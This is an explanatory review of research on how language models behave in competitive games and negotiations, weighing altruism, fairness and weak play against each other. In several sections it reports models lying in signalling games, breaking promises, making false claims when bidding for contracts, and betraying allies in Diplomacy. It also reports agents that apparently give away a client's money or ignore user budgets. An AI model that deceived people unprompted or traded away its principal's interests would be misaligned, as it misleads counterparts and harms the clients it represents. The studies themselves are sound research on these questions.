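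Researchers could test this by offering a model a sure draw at different chances of winning. A selfish, risk-neutral player would start refusing the draw when its chance of winning passed 50%, and so would a player who thinks any result under equal rules is fair. A player with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25 would keep accepting the draw until its chance reached 80%, but so might a selfish player who dislikes risk. To tell these two apart, researchers could offer the same gamble with no opponent. The risk-averse player would make the same choice, while the inequity-averse player would take the gamble at any chance above 50%.

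## How language models play competitive games

### Cooperation and competition in 25 models

Language models vary widely in how much they cooperate, but perhaps much less in how they compete. Affonso drew this conclusion from 826,990 decisions by 25 models in 38 games. In ten games that test cooperation, such as prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a competition index, all 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38.

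The index is hard to interpret because Affonso gives no formula for it. The competition category contains three kinds of sealed-bid auction and Colonel Blotto, a game in which players spread their troops over several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Affonso lists only measures of bidding here: the average bid, the bid as a share of the item's value to the bidder, and how much a model's bids vary. The index therefore probably reflects how much the models bid rather than how often they win.

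Two models can have the same average bid even if only one of them adapts to the auction's rules. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a selfish player does best by bidding the item's full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a selfish player bids less. Suppose two models value every item at 100 dollars. One bids 100 in the Vickrey auction and 50 in the first-price auction, while the other bids 75 in both. Both average 75 dollars, but only the first bids less when the winner pays their own bid.

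Auctions aren't zero-sum for the bidders, since they can all gain at the seller's expense by bidding less. An altruistic bidder has less reason to outbid a rival, because she places some value on the profit the rival makes if she loses. Bids could therefore reveal altruism, though a low bid might also come from caution.

Affonso included a true zero-sum game, matching pennies, but classed it as a coordination game and measured how often the two players' choices matched. This rate can't show whether players randomize, because two players who mix evenly match half the time, and so does a pair in which one always shows heads and the other alternates. Even better data wouldn't reveal altruism, because each round has one winner and one loser, so a linear altruist with *a* < 1 plays like a selfish player.

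The players can still draw over Affonso's 20 rounds, though. Against an opponent who always shows heads, a selfish player wins nearly every round once it spots the pattern, while a player who wants equal totals wins only ten. Affonso doesn't report results against this kind of opponent.

### Cooperation in the last round

The models also behaved very differently in the last round of ten-round games, when nobody can punish a defection. The table shows how often some of them cooperated.

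| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 seem to have cooperated mainly to keep the other player cooperating. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have applied backward induction. That mistake would be surprising in the last round, where a player only has to recognize that no rounds remain.

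Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after the other player had defected. With the standard payoffs, a linear altruist with *a* > 2/3 would cooperate in both cases. Inequity aversion or reciprocity fits Opus's behaviour better, but a model that copies the other player's last move would behave in much the same way.

Copying could also help explain the 56.9%. Opus played only against programs with fixed strategies, one of which always defects. If Opus always copied its opponent's previous move in the last round, its average cooperation rate there would still be well below 100%.

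The nine larger models played only against such programs, once per pairing, while the 16 smaller ones also played each other. The comparison between 71.5% and 1.5% is therefore inexact, because a model that reciprocates cooperates more when its opponents do. But the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after the other player cooperated.

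Cooperation also varied by developer. The four larger Claude models each cooperated about 70% of the time, and the two smaller ones about 40%. Affonso describes a decline across generations of OpenAI models and a rise across Google's, but both trends have exceptions. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, almost as often as the much older GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 35.7% was well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%.

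### Demands

Affonso also concludes that cooperative models don't make lower demands in bargaining. In games between models, their demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the money, apparently regardless of how much they cooperated. But only the 16 smaller models played each other, so this comparison excludes the four Claude models that cooperated most.

Affonso's other results point the opposite way. In the Nash demand game, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% of the money, while OpenAI's newest models, including some of the least cooperative, demanded more. But a demand of 32% isn't clear evidence of generosity. If both players demand 32%, the remaining 36% goes to nobody. A selfish player might also demand only 32% to avoid the two demands totaling more than 100%, which would leave both players with nothing.

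### Chess and poker

Chess and poker are better for revealing concern for an opponent, because a chess game can end in a draw and a poker player can win by a little or a lot. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a platform where models play both. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker. The poker score is the average amount won per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets).

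Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were the top two chess models in February 2026, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. They also led the poker ranking at about that time, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* used a different format, in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first, marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

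These rankings don't show why the other models lost. To investigate, researchers could use a chess engine much stronger than any of the players to find the moves that gave up a winning position. A weak player makes mistakes whether it is ahead or behind, while an inequity-averse player with a beta above 1/2 plays well when behind but steers towards a draw when ahead.

A weak player may also draw from a winning position because it doesn't know how to finish the game. To check for this, researchers could give the model the same position as a puzzle, with no opponent. If it found the winning move in the puzzle but repeatedly avoided it in games, weak play would be an unlikely explanation.

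In poker, inequity aversion would look like excessive caution. For example, a player with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.25 should take an even-money bet only if its chance of winning is above 80%. It would fold many profitable hands and seldom bluff. A model that regularly bets on small advantages probably doesn't have such preferences, at least in poker, but one that folds too often could be inequity-averse, risk-averse or just bad at poker.

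Game Arena records every position and move along with the models' reasoning, so much of the data needed to study whether models show concern for their opponents already exists. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

### A market in which both sides can gain

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied markets, where competitors can also gain together. They used copies of Google's Gemini Pro as players. In one of their games, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the more they produce in total, the less they earn per unit. In the main example, a firm's profit is

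own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units, but their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75. The table shows the profits from these quantities, with your own profit listed first.

| | Other produces 3.75 | Other produces 5 |
|---|---|---|
| You produce 3.75 | 28.1, 28.1 | 23.4, 31.3 |
| You produce 5 | 31.3, 23.4 | 25, 25 |

With only these two options, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both models started by producing 5. The first cut its production to 4 and then to 3.75, the second followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75.

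Yao and colleagues calculated the altruism weight that would explain each choice. Producing slightly more changes a firm's own profit at a rate of 15 − 2·(own quantity) − (other's quantity), and lowers the other firm's profit at a rate equal to the other's quantity. The two effects balance when

a = (15 − 2·own − other)/other

Producing 4 units when the other firm produces 5 gives a weight of 0.4, and the weight is 1 when both firms produce 3.75. By this measure, it took the models five rounds to go from completely selfish play to giving both firms equal weight.

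In round 9, a model produced 4.5 units against the other player's 3.75, which corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on the other's profit. That weight was gone by the final round, when a model produced 5.25 units, exactly what a selfish player should produce against 4.5. A player who valued the other's profit for its own sake would have had no reason to change. The cooperation looks more like Gemini 3 Pro's in the prisoner's dilemma, which also ended when there was nothing left to gain from it.

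The models do mention fairness in their written reasoning. In the other game, two players bid for shares of a resource, and both gain if both bid less. In one round, a model bid 0.1 against its opponent's 0.2 and earned 0.57. It decided to stay at 0.1, partly to invite the opponent to "equalize our profits" at 0.90 each. It could have earned 0.94 in that round by bidding about 0.43 against 0.2, so it was giving up profit to keep bids low. But a selfish player who expected cooperation in later rounds might do the same.

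The instructions explain some of this behaviour. In the bidding game, the prompt told the model that everyone would earn more if all bids fell, suggested signalling cooperation with a low bid, and advised punishing anyone who took advantage. When the prompt asked only for the highest profit in the current round, the models moved to the Nash equilibrium. When it asked for the highest total over all rounds but gave no advice, they changed their choices very slowly. Yao and colleagues didn't tell the models that the same game was zero-sum, so it isn't clear how much the game's description matters by itself.

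Cooperation also broke down when one firm valued the product much more than the other, and in larger groups when the models could see only the total quantity. Yao and colleagues see the second result as a sign that the models have a built-in notion of fairness, because a selfish player needs to know only the total. But a player who cooperates only with cooperators would also have trouble, since it can't tell from the total who has stopped cooperating.

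### Lying about a move

In many competitive games, players who refuse to mislead their opponents are at a disadvantage. A model may lose such a game because it cares about the opponent, is unwilling to lie, or plays badly. Changing the game can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Change | If it cares about the opponent | If it won't lie | If it plays badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Still holds back | Plays to win | Still plays badly |
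| A lie would help it and hurt nobody | Lies | Tells the truth | Lies if it notices the benefit |
| Same problem with no opponent | Solves it | Solves it | Often fails |

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) added messages to matching pennies. The model chose A or B, then sent a message to the other player, who chose next. The instructions didn't mention lying. An opponent who believes a true message wins, so a linear altruist with *a* below 1 should be as willing to lie as a selfish player. Honesty in this game therefore isn't a sign of ordinary altruism.

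The researchers ran each version of the game 144 times with each of 18 models. Eleven models lied significantly more often when a lie could help them than when every outcome was worth zero points. These models also lied more often than they did when the opponent had already moved, which made the message useless. Their lying therefore depended, at least to some extent, on whether it could help.

The comparison with a cooperative game, the stag hunt, was less clear. Both players do best if both choose A, but a player who chooses A alone gets nothing, while a player who chooses B gets 10 points whatever the other does. Only four models lied significantly more in matching pennies than in the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, models announced A but chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves. But lying doesn't change the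 10 points a player gets from B, and a partner who believes the lie and chooses A gets nothing.

Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt significantly reduced lying in matching pennies for eight of the models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying altogether, while Llama 3 70B continued to lie fairly often. Because the reminder didn't change the payoffs, the result suggests that a concern for honesty can affect competitive play. The reminder might also have prompted moral reasoning more generally.

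Weak play probably explains some of the honesty, since a weaker model may tell the truth only because it fails to identify that a lie would help. Models that did better on two reasoning tests generally adjusted their lying more when its usefulness changed, with most correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. The versions of Qwen and Mistral trained for reasoning also lied much more in matching pennies than the ordinary versions. The models that lied most did so about half the time, which is how often a perfect player would lie to another perfect player, because its messages would then reveal nothing.

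### Broken promises

Honesty is easier to separate from concern for others when only some lies hurt people. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using nine models in six games, none of them zero-sum. The prompt listed what the model and the other players had publicly promised to do, and the model then chose what to actually do. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

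Suppose three players have all promised to volunteer for a task that needs only one volunteer. If one player breaks the promise and the others keep theirs, that player gains a dollar and the others lose nothing. In a three-player public goods game, contributions grow by half and are then shared equally. A player who breaks a promise to contribute 5 tokens gains 2.5, but the other two lose 5 between them.

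Shi and colleagues counted how often models used each kind of opportunity:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model but harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The gap between the first two rows seems to reflect some concern for the group, because a model that cared only about keeping promises would have low rates in every row, and a selfish one would have high rates in both of those rows.

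But the comparison partly reflects differences between games. In the public goods game, every profitable broken promise harms the group, while in the volunteering game none does. When a model could choose between a harmless lie and a harmful one, choosing the harmless one also lowered the second figure. A broken promise that helps the group isn't always altruistic. Many of these cases came from a fishing game in which everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large, so a model may take fewer fish than it promised because it misjudges the risk.

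These results are weak evidence about honesty because the models hadn't made the promises themselves and had been told to maximize their payout. In most cases, the models' explanations showed little awareness of breaking a promise, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so they may have left this out.

### Competing for a contract

Models lied much more consistently when they competed for business. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had private information about its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the bidders' claims. Afterwards, GPT-4o also checked those claims against the private information.

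The six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions when each model made a single proposal and the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised this to between 90 and 98%. Some of these sessions could have included only minor exaggerations.

Lying didn't clearly help the models win. In contests with several rounds of discussion, allowing deception lowered the reported win rate in six of the seven pairings and left it unchanged in the other. For Kimi against Qwen, it fell from 80% to 66%. This doesn't prove that lying hurts a bidder's chances, because both bidders were apparently allowed to deceive, and a lower win rate for one can mean a higher rate for the other.

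Ying and colleagues also let models review a session and rewrite their own instructions, without changing their weights. Where deception was allowed, Qwen's win rate then rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more. A bidder that cared about the client would have a reason not to lie, even if it cared nothing about its rival or about honesty. Neither concern for the client or rival nor a commitment to honesty seems to have had much influence here.

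### Werewolf and Diplomacy

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and eliminate other players at night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove someone. *Game Arena* includes about 31,500 eight-player games of Werewolf. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking too.

In the game Werewolf, a model that plays a werewolf and won't lie about its role is likely to lose. Comparing a model's results as a werewolf and as a villager could help explain its losses, since poor reasoning should hurt it in both roles, while refusing to lie should hurt it mainly as a werewolf. The comparison is imperfect because telling a convincing lie and detecting one are different skills. A model might also hold back as a werewolf because it cares about the villagers. Its choices at night would help identify this motive,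 because choosing a victim doesn't require a lie.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* describes a version for language models. Before each move, every model can send up to five private or public messages, then all the models secretly submit their orders. Every army or fleet has the same strength, so a power often needs an ally's support to defeat another. The game involves no luck, and players can break their promises of support.

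*AI Diplomacy* tested 18 models, and its developers say the most successful ones learned to lie and betray their allies. In their Product Hunt summary, they say OpenAI's o3 won this way, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing.

This is the clearest reported case of a model holding back in a competitive game, but the reason is uncertain. Claude may have been unwilling to break its word, it may have cared about its allies, or it may have failed to notice when a betrayal would help. Altruism can affect play even if territory is zero-sum, because a player may care about one opponent more than another. The developers recorded the models' reasoning, so they could look for moments when Claude considered a profitable betrayal and rejected it. Such moments would be evidence that Claude noticed these opportunities, but it could have made the same move to keep a promise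 or to protect an ally.

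## How concern for the other side affects bargaining

Simple altruism doesn't change how someone plays a two-player zero-sum game, but it can put them at a serious disadvantage in a negotiation. If the talks fail, both sides lose, and an altruist cares about both losses. The altruist is therefore more eager to reach a deal than a selfish opponent, who can take advantage of this.

### The Nash bargaining solution

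The disagreement point is what each player gets if they fail to agree. When two people bargain over 100 dollars, it is usually zero for both. If one of them could earn 40 dollars elsewhere, it is 40 for that player and zero for the other.

In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to predict which deal the players will reach. Suppose a deal gives them utilities U1 and U2, while disagreement gives them d1 and d2. In the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the deal with the highest value of

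(U1 − d1)·(U2 − d2)

Nash showed that his bargaining rule is the only one that meets four conditions he thought reasonable. The rule never picks a deal when another would be better for both players, and it treats players in identical positions identically. Its result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's utility, or on options the players would have turned down.

If two selfish players divide a sum of 1 and the first gets x, the product of their shares is x·(1 − x). This is highest at x = 1/2, so they split the money evenly.

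Now suppose the first player is a linear altruist with weight a and the second is selfish. The altruist's utility is x + a·(1 − x), and both players still get zero if they disagree. The product becomes

[x + a·(1 − x)]·(1 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the altruist's share:

x = (1 − 2a)/(2·(1 − a))

| Altruism weight a | Altruist's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 44.4% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% |
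| 0.3 | 28.6% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

A weight of 0.4, which makes no difference in matching pennies, costs the player two-thirds of its share here.

By its own standard, the altruist does as well as a selfish player who gets an even split. At a = 0.2, its utility is 0.375 + 0.2·0.625 = 0.5. The same is true for any weight up to 0.5, because the value the altruist places on the other player's money exactly makes up for its smaller share.

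Two players who put the same weight, below 1, on each other's payoff split the money evenly, since neither is keener to agree. If one has a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.2, the more altruistic player gets about 29%. So in experiments where a model negotiates with a copy of itself, an even split is consistent with no altruism or a great deal of it.

The calculation assumes that the players know each other's preferences. An altruist who can pass for a selfish player may still get half.

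### Offers and counteroffers

Nash's solution doesn't describe how the players reach their deal. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which they take turns proposing a split, and the money loses value each time one of them refuses.

Suppose the value shrinks by 10% after each refusal. A proposer needs to offer only what the other player could get by refusing and then making the next proposal. If a selfish proposer can always get a share v, the responder will accept 0.9·v, so v = 1 − 0.9·v and the first proposer gets 52.6%.

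When an altruist with a = 0.2 bargains with a selfish player, the altruist gets about 41% of the money if it proposes first and 34% if the selfish player does. Both shares approach the Nash bargaining solution of 37.5% as delay shrinks the money less. Delay hurts the altruist more than its opponent because the altruist cares about the opponent's losses as well as its own.

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this game and two others, one about haggling over a price and one about persuading a buyer. It includes more than 954,000 games between four language models, as well as games between people and models. The games varied in how costly delay was, whether each player knew the other's cost of delay, and whether players could send messages with their offers.

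Unequal costs of delay make the bargaining game useful for studying fairness. If each refusal reduces the value of the money by 10% for the first proposer and 20% for the responder, a selfish first proposer should get about 71% of the sum. A model that still offers half either prefers equal outcomes, follows a rule of splitting evenly, or fails to account for its opponent's weaker position. Varying the sum is also informative, because it makes no difference in Rubinstein's theory, but Shapira and colleagues note that it clearly affected both people and models.

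Their fairness score needs some care. If one player gets a share p, the score is

1 − 4·(p − 1/2)²

An even split gets a fairness score of 1, a 70–30 split gets 0.84 and a 90–10 split gets 0.36. Failing to agree also scores 1, because both players get nothing. A model that refused every offer would get a perfect fairness score, although its efficiency score would be zero. A high average fairness score is a sign of even-handed deals only if the players usually agree.

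### When a threat to refuse is believable

A player who dislikes being behind can do better in bargaining than a selfish one. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder's threat to refuse a low offer is not credible. But an inequity-averse responder would rather get nothing than accept a share below alpha/(1 + 2·alpha), so a proposer who knows this has to offer more.

In the Nash solution, the advantage appears when the opponent has a better alternative. Suppose the players bargain over $100 and the selfish opponent could get $40 elsewhere. The table shows how the other player's share depends on that player's preferences.

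| Player | Opponent has no alternative | Opponent could get 40 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 50 | 30 |
| Altruist (a = 0.2) | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Inequity-averse (alpha = 0.5) | 50 | 37.5 |

If the talks fail in the second case, the inequity-averse player gets nothing and is 40 dollars behind. But the player still dislikes a deal that leaves them far behind, so the opponent must offer more to reach an agreement. When neither side has an alternative, inequity aversion doesn't raise the player's share above half, because an even split already removes the inequality.

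Two kinds of concern about the other side's payoff have opposite effects on a player's own share. A model that demands equality could be a tough negotiator, while one that values the other side's gains could be easy to exploit. Demanding equality is also risky, because an opponent who doesn't know the model dislikes inequality may make an offer that it rejects, leaving both with nothing.

### Goods that the players value differently

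Concern for the other side can also increase the total gain. Suppose two players divide four apples and four pears. Player 1 values an apple at 2 points and a pear at 1, while player 2 values an apple at 1 point and a pear at 2. If each player takes two apples and two pears, each gets 6 points. If player 1 takes all the apples and player 2 takes all the pears, each gets 8.

Two selfish players would make this swap if they knew each other's values. But each has a reason to hide her own, since a player who admits she hardly cares about pears may get less in return for giving them up. An altruist gains less from this bluff because she also cares about what the other player loses.

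A strong altruist may even give things away without getting anything back. Player 1 loses 1 point for each pear given away and player 2 gains 2, so player 1 will give pears away if a is above 1/2. Starting from the even split, player 1 gives away both pears and keeps the apples. The total rises from 12 points to 14, but player 1's score falls from 6 to 4.

Altruism can also make deals possible that would otherwise fail. Suppose a seller has no use for an old bicycle, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. The seller names one price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it. A selfish seller asks 50 dollars, sells half the time and earns 25 dollars on average, while the buyer gains 12.50 on average. A seller with a = 0.4 asks 37.50 and sells 62.5% of the time. She earns 23.44 on average, and the buyer gains 19.53.

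The altruistic seller gives up about $1.50, and the buyer gains about $7. The seller loses little because her lower price brings more sales. When negotiators don't know each other's values, moderate generosity may therefore cost little, and a generous player should make more deals than a selfish one. This prediction can help distinguish generosity from weak bargaining.

*Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports that people dividing items agreed more often, and avoided envy more easily, when their valuations differed more. The researchers then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and o1 on cases where the two sides had very similar valuations. Those cases are close to dividing a fixed sum of money, where a negotiator who cares about the other side gives up the most and adds the least value by doing so.

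### Capable models and dividing items

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied whether the models that do best for themselves also produce the fairest deals. They tested nine language model variants, along with simpler programs and ones trained by reinforcement learning. The players negotiated over items that they valued differently.

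The researchers treated the choice of negotiator as a game. In this "meta-game", each side picks a model to negotiate for it, and the payoffs come from simulated negotiations between the chosen models. They found the game's equilibria and calculated, for each model, its regret (how much a side loses by picking it instead of the best choice), the total value of its deals, and whether either side envied the other's items.

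OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness, and were also the hardest to exploit. This may be because they were good at finding trades that helped both sides, rather than more concerned for the other side. If the models differed mainly in that concern, the fairest would probably have been among the easiest to exploit.

Some Gemini and Claude models did badly against a rigid program called Tough. A selfish player should give in to an opponent who will never budge, since a small share is better than nothing, so these results don't show that the models were generous. An inequity-averse player might refuse. Smithline and colleagues also found that gradually adding strategic advice to the prompt reduced obvious mistakes, so at least some of the models' losses came from poor play.

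*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* complicates this result. It covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models. Up to ten players divided items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gain but took more of it from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models, although differences in ability mattered less in the treaty game.

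A weaker model may divide things fairly only because it isn't skilled enough to get more for itself. If so, we can't infer from its even splits what a more capable model would do. Comparing weaker and stronger models isn't conclusive, though, because their training usually differs too.

### People, models and a selfish program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most selfish players produced the largest total gain. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, each starting with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and 1 dollar, for each of the other colours.

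The players took turns proposing trades, such as five red chips for two green ones, until each had made three proposals. The other two players decided separately whether to accept. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade. The 216 human participants played 144 games. Each participant played two games and was paid a bonus equal to their gain in one of them.

The researchers repeated these games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built "Bayesian" program. The program kept a list of the values the other players might have and crossed off any that their decisions ruled out. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself. The table shows the results with three colours of chip, and its last two rows cover only accepted proposals.

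| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible total gain | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Chips offered per chip requested | 1.04 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| Proposer's average gain | $1.21 | $0.44 | $0.33 | $3.17 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people overall but gained only about a third as much from the trades it proposed. It offered 1.77 chips for each chip it requested, but the proposer's gain is better evidence of generosity than this ratio. A player who gives five chips worth 20 cents each for two worth 90 cents each offers 2.5 chips for each one requested and still gains 80 cents.

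Poor calculation could explain much of this. The models had instructions to make as much money as possible and never to propose a loss. Yet with two colours of chip, Gemini lost an average of about 31 cents per accepted proposal. Human proposers had a screen that calculated the value of a trade, whereas the models had to do their own arithmetic when proposing.

More deliberation didn't help much. In a second version, where the models wrote down three possible trades before choosing one, GPT-4o's share of the possible gain rose only from 62 to 64%. Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and found that about 90% of their proposals swapped exactly one chip for another. Such a swap looks fair by chip count but can be very unequal in value. This habit looks more like a rule of even exchange than concern for what the other player gains.

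The experiment can't show how much a player using this style would lose against a selfish opponent, because every group contained only one kind of player. In a group of three GPT-4o players, each can recover what it gives away in its own proposals when the others propose. Qian and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the models' behaviour, including training on cooperative conversations and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but say they can't tell from their data whether social norms or limits in reasoning explain it. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may calculate better.

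### Opening prices

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on NegotiationArena, a platform where models bargain in ordinary language. In one game, a seller had an item that had cost 40 units of money to make, and a buyer was willing to pay up to 60. Any price in between left both better off. Each of six models played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself, for a total of 120 as the seller and 120 as the buyer.

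Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, which could reflect generosity or weak bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. A general concern for the other side doesn't easily explain this, because a model with that concern should ask for less as a seller as well as pay more as a buyer.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned whatever its merits, fits Claude's results better. The seller always spoke first in these games, so a player that sticks near the opening price would do well as a seller, if it opens high, and badly as a buyer.

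To study anchoring, Ríos and colleagues had models play 100 games against themselves, with the seller's cost drawn from 20 to 40 and the buyer's limit from 60 to 80. They expressed each price as a fraction of the gap between the two values:

(price − seller's cost)/(buyer's limit − seller's cost)

With a cost of 30 and a limit of 70, a price of 60 becomes 0.75. Opening prices were closely related to final prices on this scale. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

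These correlations probably overstate the effect of the opening price. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45. The opening price couldn't explain any differences between games, but on this scale the opening and final prices would still be correlated, because both are calculated using the same cost and limit. A cleaner test would set opening prices at random and check whether final prices change with them.

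Sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, even though their costs differed. Selfish and altruistic sellers should both ask for more when their costs are higher, so this suggests that the models were often picking a familiar number instead of calculating a price. With these ranges, 50 is also the average midpoint between cost and limit, so a seller who opens there can look fair by accident.

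When Ríos and colleagues widened the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90, the advantage moved from the seller to the buyer, at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. Each model played against itself, so in Nash's solution equal altruism on both sides would split the gain evenly at every gap. The shift must come from something else, perhaps from prices that don't adjust enough to the players' values.

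In resource exchange, another of their games, two players are told to trade items and "maximize their total resources". The researchers score each player by the change in the number of items they hold, which makes the game zero-sum. A linear altruist with a weight below 1 would therefore refuse any trade that a selfish player would refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro regularly came out ahead as the first mover. Its opponents may have misjudged the trades, or they may have preferred a balanced mix of items, which the vague instructions allowed.

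Other work has also found that models respond too little to their circumstances. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. People adjusted their offers gradually as they learned about their opponent, but the models kept returning to fixed points at the extremes of the range of possible deals, however strong their position was. In Nash's solution, a player with a better alternative to a deal should get better terms, whether selfish or altruistic, so neither selfishness nor altruism easily explains this rigidity.

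### A real market run by models

Most of these experiments use imaginary goods. But *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had copies of its model Claude buy and sell employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them with no further human involvement. Each person had 100 dollars to spend. The copies made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and people later exchanged the goods.

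Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one determined the real exchanges. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Many items sold in more than one version, so Anthropic could compare how much the two models got for them.

For the same item, Opus earned 2.68 dollars more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the median price in the market was 12 dollars. In one case, the same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

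Haiku sold for less and paid more than Opus, and weaker bargaining is a more likely explanation than generosity for at least most of the difference. An altruist would also sell for less and pay more, but its attractive prices should help it close more deals. People with Haiku made about two fewer deals each than people with Opus.

Opening prices may have mattered here too. Haiku asked 40 dollars for a lab-grown ruby and settled for 35. Opus asked 60 for the same ruby, and buyers bid it up to 65. The asking prices already differed by 20 dollars, so Haiku's later concession explains only a small part of the final 30-dollar gap.

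In the all-Opus market, one seller priced the bicycle at about 75 dollars and a buyer offered 55. The seller suggested that they "split the difference", and they agreed on 65. This apparently fair rule treats both opening offers as equally reasonable, so a buyer who started at 45 would have paid 60. An agent that always splits the difference can therefore lose money to anyone who makes an extreme first offer, even if the agent places no value on its opponent's gain.

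Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, after allowing for the asking prices sellers had named in their interviews. Aggressive sellers got about 6 dollars more for items that sold, but their asking prices had also been much higher. Qian and colleagues discuss an experimental market, run by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote the prompts for their own negotiating agents. The results varied more than in negotiations between people. A user's instructions may therefore have a large effect in one market and hardly any in another.

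### Spending someone else's money

An agent that negotiates for a client has no money of its own at stake. If it has an altruism weight of 0.2 and divides a fixed sum with a selfish opponent, the client gets 37.5% instead of half, and that result is not a failure by the agent's own objective.

The client may not notice either. In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

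Generosity isn't always a mistake, because some clients want it. One participant in Project Deal asked his agent to be nice, since he would be trading with colleagues and didn't want to seem like a haggler. Generosity becomes a problem when the agent decides how much weight to give the other side's interests without the client's knowledge. Some models also seem to treat a client's money differently from their own. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, for example, Llama 3.3 70B offered far less when it advised a person than when it played for itself.

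An agent can also waste a user's money without being generous. Ríos and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which some buying and selling agents ignored the user's budget and others failed to reach a deal that would have helped both sides. Overspending by mistake transfers money to the seller just as altruism would, so transcripts or control tests are needed to distinguish mistakes from altruism. One such test would have the agent make the same purchase from a vending machine, where no one benefits from a higher payment. An agent that still goes over budget has a problem with following instructions or with arithmetic.

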